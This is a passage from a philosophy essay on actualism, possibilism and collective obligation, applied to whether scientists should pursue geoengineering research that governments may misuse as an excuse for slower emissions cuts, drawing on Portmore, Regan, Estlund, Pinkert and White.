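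Critics object that securitism, like actualism, excuses people from duties because of their vices. It implies that a procrastinator who would keep a firm resolution has a duty to review the paper, while one whose resolutions always collapse has none. Portmore's best answer is a case in which a thousand people will live only if Safar enters a safe's seven-digit combination correctly at the first attempt. He could press each correct key at the right time, so on the older account of ability he can open the safe. But he cannot hold more than one digit in his mind at a time, and nobody will prompt him. Nothing he could do, think or intend now would get the safe open, and Portmore finds it absurd to say that he is obliged to open it. That seems right about Safar, whose obstacle is his memory, but it is less convincing about the hopeless procrastinator, because her only obstacle is that she will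 keep choosing to do something else.

Jacob Ross noticed a different problem with securitism, that it can give a person conflicting duties at different times. In a case like his, Sally has an excellent character now, but kidnappers are going to corrupt her. The best she can now ensure is that in five years she will kill one person instead of two, although when the day comes she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Portmore's securitism implies that she now has a duty to kill one person in five years, but that when the time comes she will have a duty to kill no one. Ross's "core idea" is that a person ought at all times to do the best she can at that time, holding fixed only what is not up to her then. This avoids the problem because Sally never has a duty to kill anyone.

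Securitists reply that this concedes too much to possibilism, because Sally now has a duty that nothing she does today can ensure she will meet. Ross can answer that the duty concerns what she does in five years, when refraining will be up to her. She still ought to take any step today that would reduce the deaths from two to one. Preparing for her own failure does not make that failure permissible, and the same seems true of a research group that takes precautions against its own bad habits.

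Hybridists accept both verdicts. In *Moral Obligations*, Timmerman and Cohen consider a version of Gabi's case in which she cannot make sure today that she will spend her 500 dollars on saving three lives tomorrow. They add that the three will die painlessly if she buys her games console today and in agony if she buys it tomorrow. A view that has a single "ought" and takes her selfishness as given implies that she ought to buy the console today, and gives no grounds for criticising her if she does. Timmerman and Cohen think she must be violating a second "ought", and they offer two ways of supplying it.

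On Dual Obligations Hybridism, Gabi has two duties. One is to do the best she can now make sure of. The other is to do what she would have been obliged to do if she had always met her duties and so had a better character. When the two conflict, the first, which is based on her actual character, should guide her choice. On Single Obligation Hybridism, she has only the possibilist's duty, which is to save the three people. This view also includes an "ought" of practical reason, under which she should do the least wrong she can make sure of.

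An obvious objection to the two-duty version is that it puts people in moral dilemmas. Timmerman and Cohen reply that any such dilemma is self-imposed, since someone who had never done wrong would not be in it. They also point out that if Gabi did save the three people, she would not have been bound to fail and would have met both duties. The reply is fair, but it is of little help to Gabi while she is deciding. In practice she has to act on the securitist verdict, and the possibilist part of the theory mainly affects how others may judge her afterwards.

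### Whose best conduct possibilists assume

Possibilists judge a person by the best she could do, but their definitions do not require them to judge her as though everyone else would do their best too. In the definition given in *Probabilism*, the best course consists only of acts that the person herself can perform. A scientist cannot make a minister's decision to cut emissions, so that decision can affect the scientist's duties only by making one of her own courses of action better or worse than another.

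Fred Feldman's definition is less clear at first sight, because he put it in terms of possible worlds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, a person S ought at a time t to bring about whatever occurs in "some world accessible to S at t", provided that no accessible world without it is as good or better. A world includes everybody's conduct, so one might wonder whether ministers' freedom to behave well is enough to make a world in which they do so accessible to a scientist.

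Feldman's remarks about advice suggest that it is not. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told, and whose turning right will save hundreds of lives. "Should we tell him to turn right?" Feldman asks. "Obviously not." Nothing in the example suggests that the child is unable to obey. If Feldman assumed the best of everyone, the adviser's best course would be to say "right", and the child would obey. Instead, he takes the child's contrariness as given and asks what the adviser can best do. Similarly, he thinks that the professor ought to agree to the review, but that a friend who knows she will never write it ought to tell her to decline.

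Michael Zimmerman gives the reason for treating other people's acts differently. Defending his verdict on the nervous flyer, he wrote that what "matters, according to possibilism, is what one can control." He was discussing one man's choices, but the principle also applies when another person is involved. The flyer controls whether he boards, but a scientist does not control whether a parliament passes a climate law.

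Woodard and Portmore both reject this kind of possibilism and describe it in the same way. According to Woodard, in *What's wrong with possibilism*, possibilists hold that what Smith ought to do depends on how another person *would* respond to his act, but on how Smith himself *could best* respond. Woodard thinks that other people's responses and Smith's own should be treated alike. In Portmore's example, Pre must decide whether to accept a reviewing job. Pre will then go through a process such as teletransportation, and the person who comes out, Post, will have all of Pre's habits and will never start the review. Philosophers disagree about whether Post would be the same person as Pre. On the account of options that Portmore attributes to Feldman and Zimmerman, Pre ought to accept if Post is Pre, and to decline if Post is somebody else. Portmore finds this curious, since the review goes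 unwritten in either case and Pre can do equally little about it.

That may be a good objection to possibilism, but it doesn't support asking scientists to assume the best of governments. Woodard and Portmore would remove the difference between our own acts and other people's by letting people take some of their own failings as given too, and neither suggests doing so by pretending that other people will behave well.

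Most possibilists can agree with actualists that scientists should consider what governments will do. In the research case, good use is worth 10, no research 6 and misuse 0, and only the governments can ensure that the research is used well. If they would misuse it, the best outcome the scientists can achieve is 6, so a possibilist should advise against the research, just as an actualist does. Someone who argues that the research ought to go ahead because governments *could* use it well needs a further premise, such as that scientists and governments share a duty as a group.

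### "I'm not going to" and "they're not going to"

The political philosopher David Estlund has argued that unwillingness does not cancel a duty. The likelihood that people will not do something they are able to do, he writes, "simply does not bear on whether they morally should." Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, agrees, so long as the unwilling person is the one whose duty is in question. If you tell a man that he ought to save a drowning child, he may refute you by answering "But I can't", but not by answering "But I'm not gonna".

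Enoch then gives Professor Procrastinate an assistant, who decides whether to accept reviewing requests on the professor's behalf. The professor's habits do not release her from the duty to accept and to review on time, but they give the assistant an excellent reason to decline. Possibilists say that the professor ought to decline only *given that* she will not write the review, because she could write it. The assistant's duty to decline is unconditional, since the assistant cannot write the review and is not neglecting any better option. Scientists who expect governments to misuse their work are in the assistant's position. They ought to plan for that misuse, even though the governments ought to use the research well.

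Enoch defends a bolder claim, which he calls Merely Circumstances, that the expected behaviour of third parties matters to a person's duties in the same way as any other fact about her situation. On this view, whether the behaviour is *wrong* makes no difference in itself. Suppose a child is drowning in a swimming pool and the lifeguard is not going to jump in. A bystander who can swim ought to jump in. It would be bizarre for the bystander to ask first whether the lifeguard was breaking a moral rule or had a good excuse, because what matters is that the child needs help and nobody else will give it.

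If this is right, it simplifies the moral hazard objection. Scientists deciding whether to go ahead need to know how much governments would slow their emissions cuts in response and how much harm that would do, but not whether the governments would be culpable. A delay caused by an honest mistake would count against the research as heavily as an equally harmful delay caused by lobbying.

Liam Murphy's work on charitable giving challenges Enoch's claim. Murphy argues that nobody has to give more to famine relief than she would if everyone did their share, because it is unfair to make some people bear the burden of others' failures. A scientist might similarly object to abandoning valuable work because ministers behave badly. Enoch replies that it makes little difference to the person in need why help has fallen short. Murphy also limits his argument to collective duties to help. Applying it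 here would be a stretch in any case, because a limit on how much a person must sacrifice to make up for others' failures does not show that she may start something others will use to do harm.

Two of the limits Enoch sets on his claim affect scientists. First, if governments learn that researchers will adjust to whatever governments do, they may have less reason to behave well, and scientists should then count that effect among the consequences of adjusting. Second, some scientists belong to the body whose conduct they are predicting. A scientist on a ministry's advisory panel, for example, may expect the panel to approve a misleading summary. She can treat the other members' votes as part of her circumstances, but if she treats her own vote that way, she is back to saying "I'm not gonna". For such mixed cases, Enoch suggests only asking separately what the panel ought to do and what she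 ought to do.

### What the scientists still control

Even when governments' conduct is taken as given, it can still depend on what the scientists do. A prediction about a government is always a prediction about how it would respond to something, and scientists have some choice about what it responds to.

Scientists control how they publish their work, though careful wording may not restrain a ministry. A group can publish its findings about risks together with its findings about cooling. It can also refuse to call its work a "great solution", the kind of description that lowered support for emissions cuts in the experiment Irvine and his colleagues reported.

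They can also argue for rules about how governments may use the results. They control whether they argue for the rules but not whether governments adopt them, so the value of arguing depends on a prediction about how governments would react.

Finally, the scientists can plan from the start to end their programme if governments begin citing it as a reason for delay. Stopping would be their own later act, so actualists and possibilists will disagree about whether the option counts if the group would not in fact take it. The group might find it hard to stop, because by then it would have staff to pay and papers to finish. If it doubts its own resolve, it could make arrangements in advance, as Portmore's drinker does with the lift home. For instance, it could accept funding that ends unless an outside panel renews it. Even if the group does stop, it can only withhold later results, since it cannot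 take back what it has published.

### A fourth option

These possibilities make the choice between research and no research too narrow. Suppose the scientists could also *research and press for limits on use*, carrying out the programme and spending the following years arguing for rules that forbid governments to count future geoengineering towards their emissions targets. If governments adopted the rules, they would still cut emissions too slowly, but no more slowly than before, and there might be a way to relieve some of the heat. Let that outcome be worth 8. If the scientists did not press, or pressed and failed, governments would use the research as an excuse and the outcome would be worth 0. No research is still worth 6. An outcome worth 10 would require governments to do more than the scientists could persuade them to do.

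What the scientists ought to do now depends on two predictions, one about governments and one about themselves.

| Prediction | Actualism | Possibilism | Securitism | Hybridism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments would refuse limits however hard the scientists pressed | No research | No research | No research | No research |
| Governments would accept limits under steady pressure, and the scientists can make sure of keeping it up and would do so | Research and press | Research and press | Research and press | Research and press |
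| Governments would accept limits under steady pressure, but the scientists would give up, whatever they now resolve | No research | Research and press | No research | A duty to research and press, but no research as the guide to action |

The four views disagree only in the last row, where the expected failure is the scientists' own. Jackson and Pargetter, who make "ought" relative to a set of options, would say there that the scientists ought to research and press, but that if the choice is only whether to begin, they ought not to. When governments would refuse any limits, even a possibilist drops the fourth option, because no effort by the scientists would bring about the outcome valued at 8. The verdicts still depend on the values. If even misused research were better than none, none of the four views would imply that the scientists ought not to start.

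When a research group discusses its plans, "ministers would never accept limits" counts differently from "we would never keep up the campaign," though the two can sound like the same kind of realism. The remark about ministers, if it is true, is a reason against the research on every view in the table. Possibilists will not accept the remark about the campaign as an excuse, and securitists will accept it only if no commitment the group could make today would keep the campaign going.

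Such a commitment will often be available. Before starting the research, the group could hire people solely to argue for limits, and pay for several years of their work in advance. If that would keep up the pressure, the scientists can now guarantee the 8, and a securitist will tell them to go ahead. So will an actualist, because starting that way would lead to 8 rather than 0. A possibilist may complain that the scientists ought to have kept up the campaign without binding themselves, but she has no reason to prefer no research.

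## What researchers and policymakers ought to do together

No scientist can bring about the outcome worth 10 on her own, but scientists and governments could do so together. If they ought to, then doing the research seems to be the scientists' share, whatever governments are likely to do. This is the strongest argument for letting other people's best conduct affect what a scientist ought to do, because it does not assume she controls a parliament. Its weak point is the inference from what scientists and governments ought to do together to what an individual scientist ought to do.

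### Two people with a button each

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) distinguishes two ideas behind utilitarianism. One is that a person who follows the correct theory should produce the best results she can in her circumstances, including what other people are going to do. The other is that if everyone follows the theory, they should produce the best results they can as a group. Regan uses a simple example to show that a theory can satisfy the first idea without satisfying the second.

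Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence whether the other pushes. The outcomes have these values:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. Since Poof left his button alone, Whiff would have reduced the value of the outcome from 6 to 0 by pushing. The same is true of Poof. Each has done the best he could given what the other did, as act-utilitarianism requires, but they get 6 when they could have had 10. If both had pushed, each would also have done the best he could. Both outcomes are therefore consistent with the instruction to do what is best given the other person's act, so following it does not guarantee the better one.

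To most people, it first seems obvious that both should push. J. L. Mackie defended act-utilitarianism on roughly these grounds, arguing that rational people of goodwill who know this about each other would settle on the best combination. Regan agrees that both should push but denies that act-utilitarianism explains why. If Poof doesn't push, however foolish his reason, act-utilitarianism requires Whiff not to push either, even if Whiff had good reason to expect him to push.

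Peter Singer and others have suggested dividing the credit for what a group achieves among its members. Regan shows that this method can lead people to choose wrongly. Suppose that any sixty people out of a hundred can produce a benefit of 110 by working together, that extra helpers add nothing, and that anyone who stays out can produce a benefit of 1 alone. If ninety-nine people are already taking part, the hundredth would get credit for 110 ÷ 100, or 1.1, by joining them. By this method he should join, although his help adds nothing. Now suppose the joint benefit is 50 and fifty-nine people are taking part. The sixtieth would get credit for 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83, so by this method he should stay out, although his help would secure the whole 50. A research team that justifies its work by its share in a worldwide achievement could make either mistake.

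Another rule would require each person to do their part in whatever plan would be best if everyone followed it. Whiff and Poof would then both have to push, and if both obeyed they would get 10. But Whiff would have to push even if Poof was certain not to, in which case they would get 0. Anyone who says that scientists should do the research because it is their part, and leave governments to answer for theirs, relies on this rule. If the governments are unwilling, scientists who follow it will bring about the worst of the three outcomes.

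### Joining with whoever is willing

Regan wants a theory that works however many people follow it. He calls a theory adaptable if the people who follow it always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. A theory that only specifies which acts to do cannot be adaptable, as the two-button case shows. When Poof does not push, the theory has to require Whiff not to push, because pushing would produce 0. The same holds for Poof when Whiff does not push. So if neither pushes, both have followed the theory but produced only 6.

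Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, therefore also requires a certain attitude and way of deciding. Each person should be willing to join with others in producing the best results. They should find out who else is willing and how the rest will behave. They should then work out the best plan for the willing group, given how the rest will behave, and do their part in it.

If Whiff and Poof are both willing, they both push and get 10. If only Whiff is willing and Poof is not going to push, Whiff should not push either. They get 6, and Whiff has done everything the theory requires but Poof has not. If neither is willing and neither pushes, they again get 6, but both have violated the theory, even though neither could have improved the outcome by pushing alone.

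The theory can look circular, because Whiff's plan depends on whether Poof is cooperating, and vice versa. Jonathan Harrison raised this objection to a similar suggestion by the economist Roy Harrod. Regan spends two of his hardest chapters arguing that the objection is mistaken. He also acknowledges that his claim to have found an adaptable theory does not account for side effects of the decision procedure itself, such as the effort it takes.

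For the research programme, Regan's theory gives different answers depending on the governments. If they are willing to use the research alongside emissions cuts, they belong to the cooperating group. The best plan for that group is for the scientists to do the research and the governments to use it well, which is worth 10, so the scientists should go ahead. If the governments are unwilling, the scientists can only cooperate with one another. They should take the misuse as given and settle for 6. (How sure they need to be that a government is willing is a further question.)

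An actualist would give the same two answers. Here, governments decide how to use the research after the scientists have done it, so the actualist only has to ask how governments would respond. Regan's theory adds something when each side is waiting for the other. Suppose a parliament could pass a law forbidding the government to count future geoengineering towards its emissions targets, and the scientists and the parliament must each commit before seeing what the other has done. The outcome is worth 10 if the scientists start the research and the parliament passes the law, 6 if neither acts, and 0 if the research starts without the law. The law without the research is worth 4, because the parliament has used time and goodwill that could have gone into cutting emissions.

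The scientists may decline to start research because they correctly predict that parliament will not pass the law, while parliament does not pass it because it correctly predicts that there will be no research. Each side has done the best it could given what the other did, so actualists have nothing to criticise in either decision. On Regan's theory, both sides have still acted wrongly if neither was willing to cooperate or tried to find out whether the other was.

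In practice, some governments would be willing and others would not, and scientists cannot publish their results only for the willing ones. Regan's theory then requires the scientists to compare the value of forgoing the research, which is 6, with the value of the outcome in which the willing governments use it well and the rest use it as an excuse. If that mixed outcome were worth 7, the scientists should join the willing governments and go ahead. If it were worth 4, they should not, and a willing government ought to agree, because the best plan for the cooperating group would be to forgo the research.

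### The surgeon and the stitcher

Estlund's *Prime Justice* (2017) describes a case much like the two buttons, but one in which it is harder to accept that nobody has done wrong. A patient will die, though not painfully, unless Dr Slice removes a tumour and Dr Patch stitches the wound. If Slice operates and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Both doctors are going golfing, and each would go whether or not the other turned up to treat the patient.

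Slice should not cut, because nobody will be there to stitch the wound, and Patch has no reason to turn up, because there will be no wound to stitch. Possibilists cannot easily fault either doctor, since neither can save the patient while the other is golfing. Yet the patient dies, and the two doctors together could have prevented it.

Estlund sets out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: it is morally wrong to leave the patient to die, nothing is morally wrong unless somebody had an obligation to act differently, and neither doctor had such an obligation. In *Prime Justice* he leaves the problem open and argues only that it arises well beyond political philosophy. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) proposes giving up the second claim. He says that the doctors fall under a "Plural Requirement" that Slice cut and Patch stitch: if Slice cuts, Patch is obliged to stitch;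 if Patch is going to stitch, Slice is obliged to cut; and it ought to be the case that both happen. The last condition is needed because if both doctors go golfing, they violate neither conditional obligation. A plural requirement is not an obligation of either doctor or of the pair.

Estlund's proposal explains why the patient has a complaint, but he admits that he has not defined the "ought" in the last condition. The proposal won't satisfy someone who wants to know which doctor to blame, but it is more useful for showing what does not follow from a requirement on several people. The conjunction principle, on which "A and B ought to be done" implies "A ought to be done", is much less plausible when A and B are different people's acts than when one person does both. It ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches, but it does not follow that Slice ought to cut. If she cut and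 Patch did not stitch, the patient would die in agony. Estlund (2020) makes the same point about social justice in *Replies to critics*, where he argues that an act can be part of what is required of people together without being required on its own.

This undermines the argument from what scientists and governments ought to do together. Perhaps it ought to be the case that scientists do the research and governments use it alongside emissions cuts, but that does not imply that scientists ought to do the research when governments will not do the rest. Although the group requirement cannot by itself justify starting the research, it still gives citizens a reason to criticise what happens, and it implies that a government ought to use the research well if scientists go ahead.

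Zofia Stemplowska doubts that the doctors can save the patient. She compares them to two strangers in separate rooms, each with a thousand numbered buttons, who will save someone's life only if they press the same number. The strangers cannot communicate and clearly cannot save the person in any useful sense. Estlund replies that neither stranger knows which button to press, whereas Slice knows where to cut and Patch knows where to stitch. If each tried to do her part, both would succeed.

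Governments and scientists are somewhere between the doctors and the strangers. A ministry that intended to use the research well would know not to treat it as an excuse for delay, but it might not know how fast it should cut emissions once the technology is available, since economists and philosophers disagree about that. If two governments tried in good faith to do their parts and settled on different rates, they would fail partly for lack of coordination. Scientists could help prevent this by making clear in advance what kind of use their research is meant to support.

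### Being ready to cooperate

Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, thinks that the people in such cases must be at fault in some way, but that we have looked for the fault in the wrong place. In his example, Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each employs 100 people, and 100 people downstream live by fishing. Waste from either factory would kill all the fish. If only one factory produced cleanly, it would go out of business. So 300 people keep their livelihoods if both produce cleanly, 200 if both pollute, and 100 if only one pollutes. Ann and Ben both pollute, each would pollute even if the other stopped, and both know all this.

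If Ann produced cleanly, she would only put her own employees out of work, so Pinkert does not say that she ought to. He also rejects the idea that Ann and Ben have acted wrongly *as a pair*. He doubts that just any collection of people can have obligations, and he points out that blaming the pair can be unfair to its members. If Ann would gladly have stopped polluting had Ben stopped too, she is doing all that anyone could expect of her, and she should not share the blame when the fault is entirely Ben's.

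Pinkert criticises Ann and Ben for their unreadiness to act differently if the other did. On his view, a person ought to do what is best given what others actually do, and she ought also to be someone who would do what was best if they acted differently. Ann fails this standard because she would have kept polluting if Ben had stopped, and Ben fails it in the same way. Pinkert treats the standard as a requirement of good character. Someone who cares about the fishing families as she should will protect them when she gets the chance, and Ann would not. He proves that, if people would always know how the others were acting, any group that misses the best outcome it could have reached must include someone who fails his standard.

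This gives a better answer about the doctors than Estlund's does. Slice and Patch are both at fault because each would have gone golfing even if the other had been waiting in the operating theatre. If Patch had been ready to come, Slice could have saved the patient by turning up, so she would have been wrong to go golfing. If both had been ready to come, the patient would have lived.

It also distinguishes between two groups of scientists who say they decline to do the research because they expect governments to misuse it. The first group would start if governments adopted and kept to good rules. The second would refuse under any government, because its members would rather work on something else. If the prediction of misuse is correct, both groups do the right thing. But the second group helps make the best outcome unreachable, and its accurate prediction about governments does not excuse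 that. Similarly, a government that would have misused the research cannot defend itself by pointing out that nobody did the research.

A common argument for going ahead with research is that someone else will do it anyway. Pinkert discusses a similar case, in which a rich warlord will buy a fixed number of weapons and so many dealers are offering them that one dealer's refusal won't change how many he gets. Pinkert concludes that the dealer does not act wrongly by offering her weapons, but that she must be ready to withhold them if enough other dealers would do the same, and should tell them so. She could sign a contract that binds her only when a certain number of dealers have signed. The simplest signal would be to stop selling, though Pinkert accepts that this may be too great a sacrifice if the others have no interest in cooperating. A research group that makes the same argument is in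 much the same position. It may be right about the other groups, but it should be able to say on what terms it would stop, and it should tell those groups.

### Must a moral theory give the best result when everyone follows it?

Pinkert and Regan both assume moral harmony, the idea that if everyone did everything morality requires, they would together produce the best results they could. Portmore defends a version of it in *Maximalism and Moral Harmony* (2018), on which a moral theory should guarantee that the people who satisfy it, however many they are, produce the morally best outcome *that they have the option of producing*. This is close to Regan's adaptability but less demanding, because Portmore counts as people's options only what they can control through attitudes that respond to reasons, such as beliefs and intentions. The strangers with a thousand buttons each have no such control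 over whether their numbers match, so a theory is not defective if they follow it and fail. Because people also control their attitudes in this sense, a theory can require them to be disposed to cooperate as well as to act in certain ways.

Mark Budolfson argues in Campbell and Torpman's collection *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024) that morality need not be harmonious, using examples in which people who all do as morality requires are together worse placed to achieve its aims. Harmony is also hard to argue for. One argument starts from the premise that an act is right only if it belongs to the best thing the group could do, but act-utilitarians deny that premise, as Pinkert recognises. He relies instead on the intuition that something must have gone morally wrong when people knowingly and needlessly miss the best outcome.

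The example of the doctors makes that intuition hard to resist. But a theory that is harmonious when everyone follows it can still be disastrous when only some people do, like the rule that Whiff and Poof must always push. The versions of harmony that Regan and Portmore defend avoid this problem because they apply however many people comply. For the same reason, neither supports doing research that unwilling governments will misuse. The scientists who comply must produce the best outcome open to *them*, which is the one worth 6.

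### Whether a cooperative attitude changes the case

Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen, also writing in Campbell and Torpman's collection, object that philosophers who add a cooperative attitude to the list of options are describing a different case. Whiff and Poof choose independently, and neither can affect what the other does. But a person who is cooperative in these philosophers' sense would push if the other person pushed, which connects the two choices.

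Even in the new case, one person's cooperative attitude is not enough. Suppose Whiff is cooperative and has to choose first. He knows that Poof will not push whatever happens, so he does not push. Poof must then choose between an outcome worth 0 and one worth 6, so he does not push either. Both have done the best they could, and they still have only 6. Bykvist and Jensen conclude that Whiff would need to *make* Poof cooperative, and that the mere possibility of winning him over is not enough.

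They add that cooperation usually takes time and effort. If being cooperative reduces the payoff by *c* per person, then two cooperative people who push get 10 − 2*c*, whereas two people who push without that effort get 10. So if *c* is above zero, cooperating is no longer the best thing the pair could do. Giving the cooperative attitude some value of its own could make up for this, but only if that value were at least as large as the reduction.

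Pinkert can answer the complaint about influence, because he never claims that one person's readiness will improve the outcome. If Ann became ready to stop polluting while Ben did not, she would still have to pollute to save her employees' jobs, and the fishing families would still lose their livelihoods. The only change would be that Ben alone was now at fault. When Whiff chooses first, Pinkert would say that Poof is at fault, since Poof would not have pushed even if Whiff had.

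Pinkert concedes that his view does not extend to cases where people choose at the same moment and have had no chance to talk, because nobody can be ready to match a choice that she cannot see. He thinks Regan's theory has the same limit, since Whiff cannot find out whether Poof is willing just by thinking about it. But if the two can talk first, the best thing each can do is agree to push, which gives the other confidence. Scientists and governments are closer to this second case than to the original one, because they meet on advisory panels and at funding reviews, and a ministry can publish its intentions before a programme begins.

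The objection about cost also loses some of its force there. Two people who push without trying to cooperate get 10 only if they happen to expect the right thing of each other. If they would otherwise get 6, cooperating is an improvement as long as 10 − 2*c* is more than 6, which means that *c*, the cost to each, must be less than 2. But Bykvist and Jensen are right that being able to talk to someone doesn't mean being able to change his mind. If the scientists approach a government and it remains unwilling, their own good attitude has not made the 10 available, and they should not act as if it had.

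### Whether scientists and governments form a group

So far the argument has relied only on individuals and their attitudes to one another. Claiming that scientists and governments have an obligation *as a group* requires saying more about what kind of group they are. Vuko Andrić, another contributor to Campbell and Torpman's collection, contrasts structured groups such as companies and universities, which have procedures for making decisions, with unstructured ones such as the passengers on a bus. It is fairly easy to think of a company as having duties because it can decide what to do, whereas bus passengers can't decide anything as a group until somebody organises them.

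A ministry or a research council is a structured group, but the world's climate scientists and governments taken together are not. They have no meeting at which they could decide that the scientists will do the research and the governments will cut emissions, and nobody could enforce such a decision.

One exception is a government that runs its own programme, since it may decide both whether to do the research and how to use it. It is then in Professor Procrastinate's position, and actualists and possibilists will disagree about whether it ought to start if it would in fact misuse the results. But the scientists it employs are separate people, and they may have good reason to refuse the work even if possibilists are right about what the government ought to do.

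Some philosophers think that unstructured groups can have duties, which rest on their members' duties. Andrić discusses four accounts of what the members must do. They might have to turn the group into an organisation that can act, to reason about what "we" should do and deduce their own parts from that, to be prepared to do their parts if they are sure enough that others will, or simply to care enough about what is at stake. He warns that these accounts can easily become circular. If the group's duty consists of its members' duties, we can't explain the members' duties by saying that they must help the group do its duty.

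He also asks why anyone should organise a group merely because it would have a duty once organised. A person who makes a promise gains a duty to keep it, but that is no reason to make the promise. Scientists and governments' reason to organise has to come from the outcomes. A standing agreement on how governments may use the research might raise the value of the outcome from 6 to 10, and that is worth some effort whether or not the parties already have a duty as a group. The scientists' share of that effort would include telling governments on what terms they would start research and asking what the governments would do in return. They can do both before starting, and if the governments refuse, they can still decide not to do the research.

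## Objections to treating wrongdoing as a fact to plan around

Scientists who hold back because they expect governments to misuse their research are letting other people's wrongdoing determine what they do. The case for holding back has so far rested on its leading to an outcome valued at 6, while going ahead leads to one valued at 0. Several philosophers object to reasoning from predicted wrongdoing even when the prediction is true and the calculations are correct. They think such reasoning can be evasive, or can give wrongdoers too much influence over how everyone else lives.

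### Forecasting what one could decide

White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, imagines a friend who has just come into a large sum of money. When you ask what he will do with it, he says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that saving it would be better, but insists he is only making a forecast that anyone who knows him would make. Something seems wrong with this answer even if the forecast is accurate. White describes it as a kind of bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for hiding from oneself that one is free to choose.

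Berislav Marušić worked out this complaint in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He calls the friend's mistake epistemic evasion. A person commits it when she settles whether she will do something that is up to her by looking at evidence about herself, instead of weighing the reasons for and against doing it. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, illustrate the point with a marathon that allots its places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on each. Yet you can plan to run *if* you get a place, whereas it makes no sense to plan to run if you turn out to run. Evidence that people like you often give up should make you ask whether the race is worth the effort, and train harder if it is, rather than predict your own decision as you would predict the result of the lottery.

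By this standard, Professor Procrastinate evades her decision when she declines the review because she would never write it. White thinks the standard is too strict. Suppose it would be nice to ring your mother on Mother's Day, but you know from experience that you would say something cruel once she was on the phone. Sending an email instead seems right. When you predict your cruelty, you accept that whatever you decide *now* about how to speak to her, you would abandon that decision during the call. You do not deny that the cruel words would be your choice and your fault.

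Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that a person can be certain of her future choice and still regard it as hers to make. Suppose your best friend tells you that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement enough to become certain of it. You still have to make the decision, and your certainty does not stop you from coming to see the reasons for it. Hieronymi contrasts this with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does. The patient can only plan around that risk, whereas the adoption still depends on your decision even though you are certain of it. So if the professor makes a mistake, it cannot simply be forecasting her own conduct. Hieronymi thinks that someone in the professor's position should look for a way to make herself write, such as a bet that raises the stakes, and should decline if she can't find one. Merely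 resolving more firmly to write would be irresponsible, because other people would bear the risk.

Forecasting one's own failure therefore need not be bad faith, but some people misuse such forecasts. In White's example, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. A friend has just told him an embarrassing one, and he reasons that since he will let it out sooner or later, he may as well tell it tonight, when it will make him popular. White concludes that a reason for settling for second best counts only if it is not also a reason against doing the best thing. Sparing your mother's feelings is no reason against a kind phone call, so it can justify sending the email instead. Popularity is a reason against keeping the secret at all, and loyalty has already outweighed it, so it cannot justify telling the secret tonight. If Pierre expected to blurt the secret out later in a way that would hurt his friend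 much more, White would let him tell it now.

White is less sure about Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet because she will probably relapse, and keeping it would then save her ten dollars. Her thrift does not conflict with giving up for good, so the rule that condemns Pierre does not condemn her. But throwing the packet away would help her succeed, so White is inclined to think that the cost of throwing it away should count for less. A research group reasons like Patty if it refuses to register its plans in advance because registration would embarrass it if it later suppressed its results.

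Jennie Louise, in *I Won't Do It!* (2009), also allows people to consider predictions of their own wrongdoing when deciding what to do, but only under certain conditions. There may be no set of conditions that satisfies everyone. Baker argues that common-sense morality contains three principles that cannot all be true, so any solution will conflict with some part of ordinary moral practice.

### Whether the point carries over to other people

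Marušić's objection applies to a minister who says that his government will "realistically" miss its emissions target, as though the outcome were outside his control. It does not apply to scientists who predict what governments will do, because they do not make the governments' decisions.

Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, argue from the other direction that whatever we may take into account about other people, we may also take into account about ourselves. If a friend asked whom to hire as a firefighter, you would warn her against a coward. If you are the coward and someone offers you the job, it would be absurd to ignore your cowardice, and they think Marušić's theory requires you to. In a variant they use against White, you are also slightly weaker than the next candidate, though not by enough to make you turn the job down if you were brave. Public safety is then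 a reason against even the best course, which is to take the job and act bravely. By White's rule, you could not cite public safety as a reason to decline, even though your cowardice might get people killed.

Schwenkler and Bierson explain Pierre's mistake using Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between ordinary reasons and rules, rights and promises. Ordinary reasons concern good or bad results and can be weighed against each other, whereas a rule removes options before the weighing starts. A chess player who has already moved her king cannot castle, so it is pointless to tell her that castling would save her queen. Pierre's duty to his friend similarly excludes telling the secret to be popular, whatever he expects to do next week. The same applies to other people's failures. If you may not steal something small to stop yourself from stealing something larger later, you may not steal it to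 stop somebody else either. Schwenkler and Bierson do not treat such rules as absolute, since they would let a rescuer steal food if she would otherwise be likely to eat what a stranded child needs to survive.

This is a better guide for scientists than a general ban on forecasting. Nobody has a right to have a study of stratospheric aerosols go ahead, so before it starts, the scientists can weigh expected misuse like any other bad result. But if they have promised the communities near a test site that they will publish everything they find, they cannot break that promise just because a ministry will quote the findings selectively. They would need to expect something much worse.

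### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams described a research choice of this kind in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot take it because he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the work will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would advance the research much faster.

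A utilitarian will tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Actualists and possibilists who judge acts by their results will agree, because George would work slowly if he took the job, and neither he nor anyone advising him controls what the other chemist does. Williams's objection therefore applies to both views.

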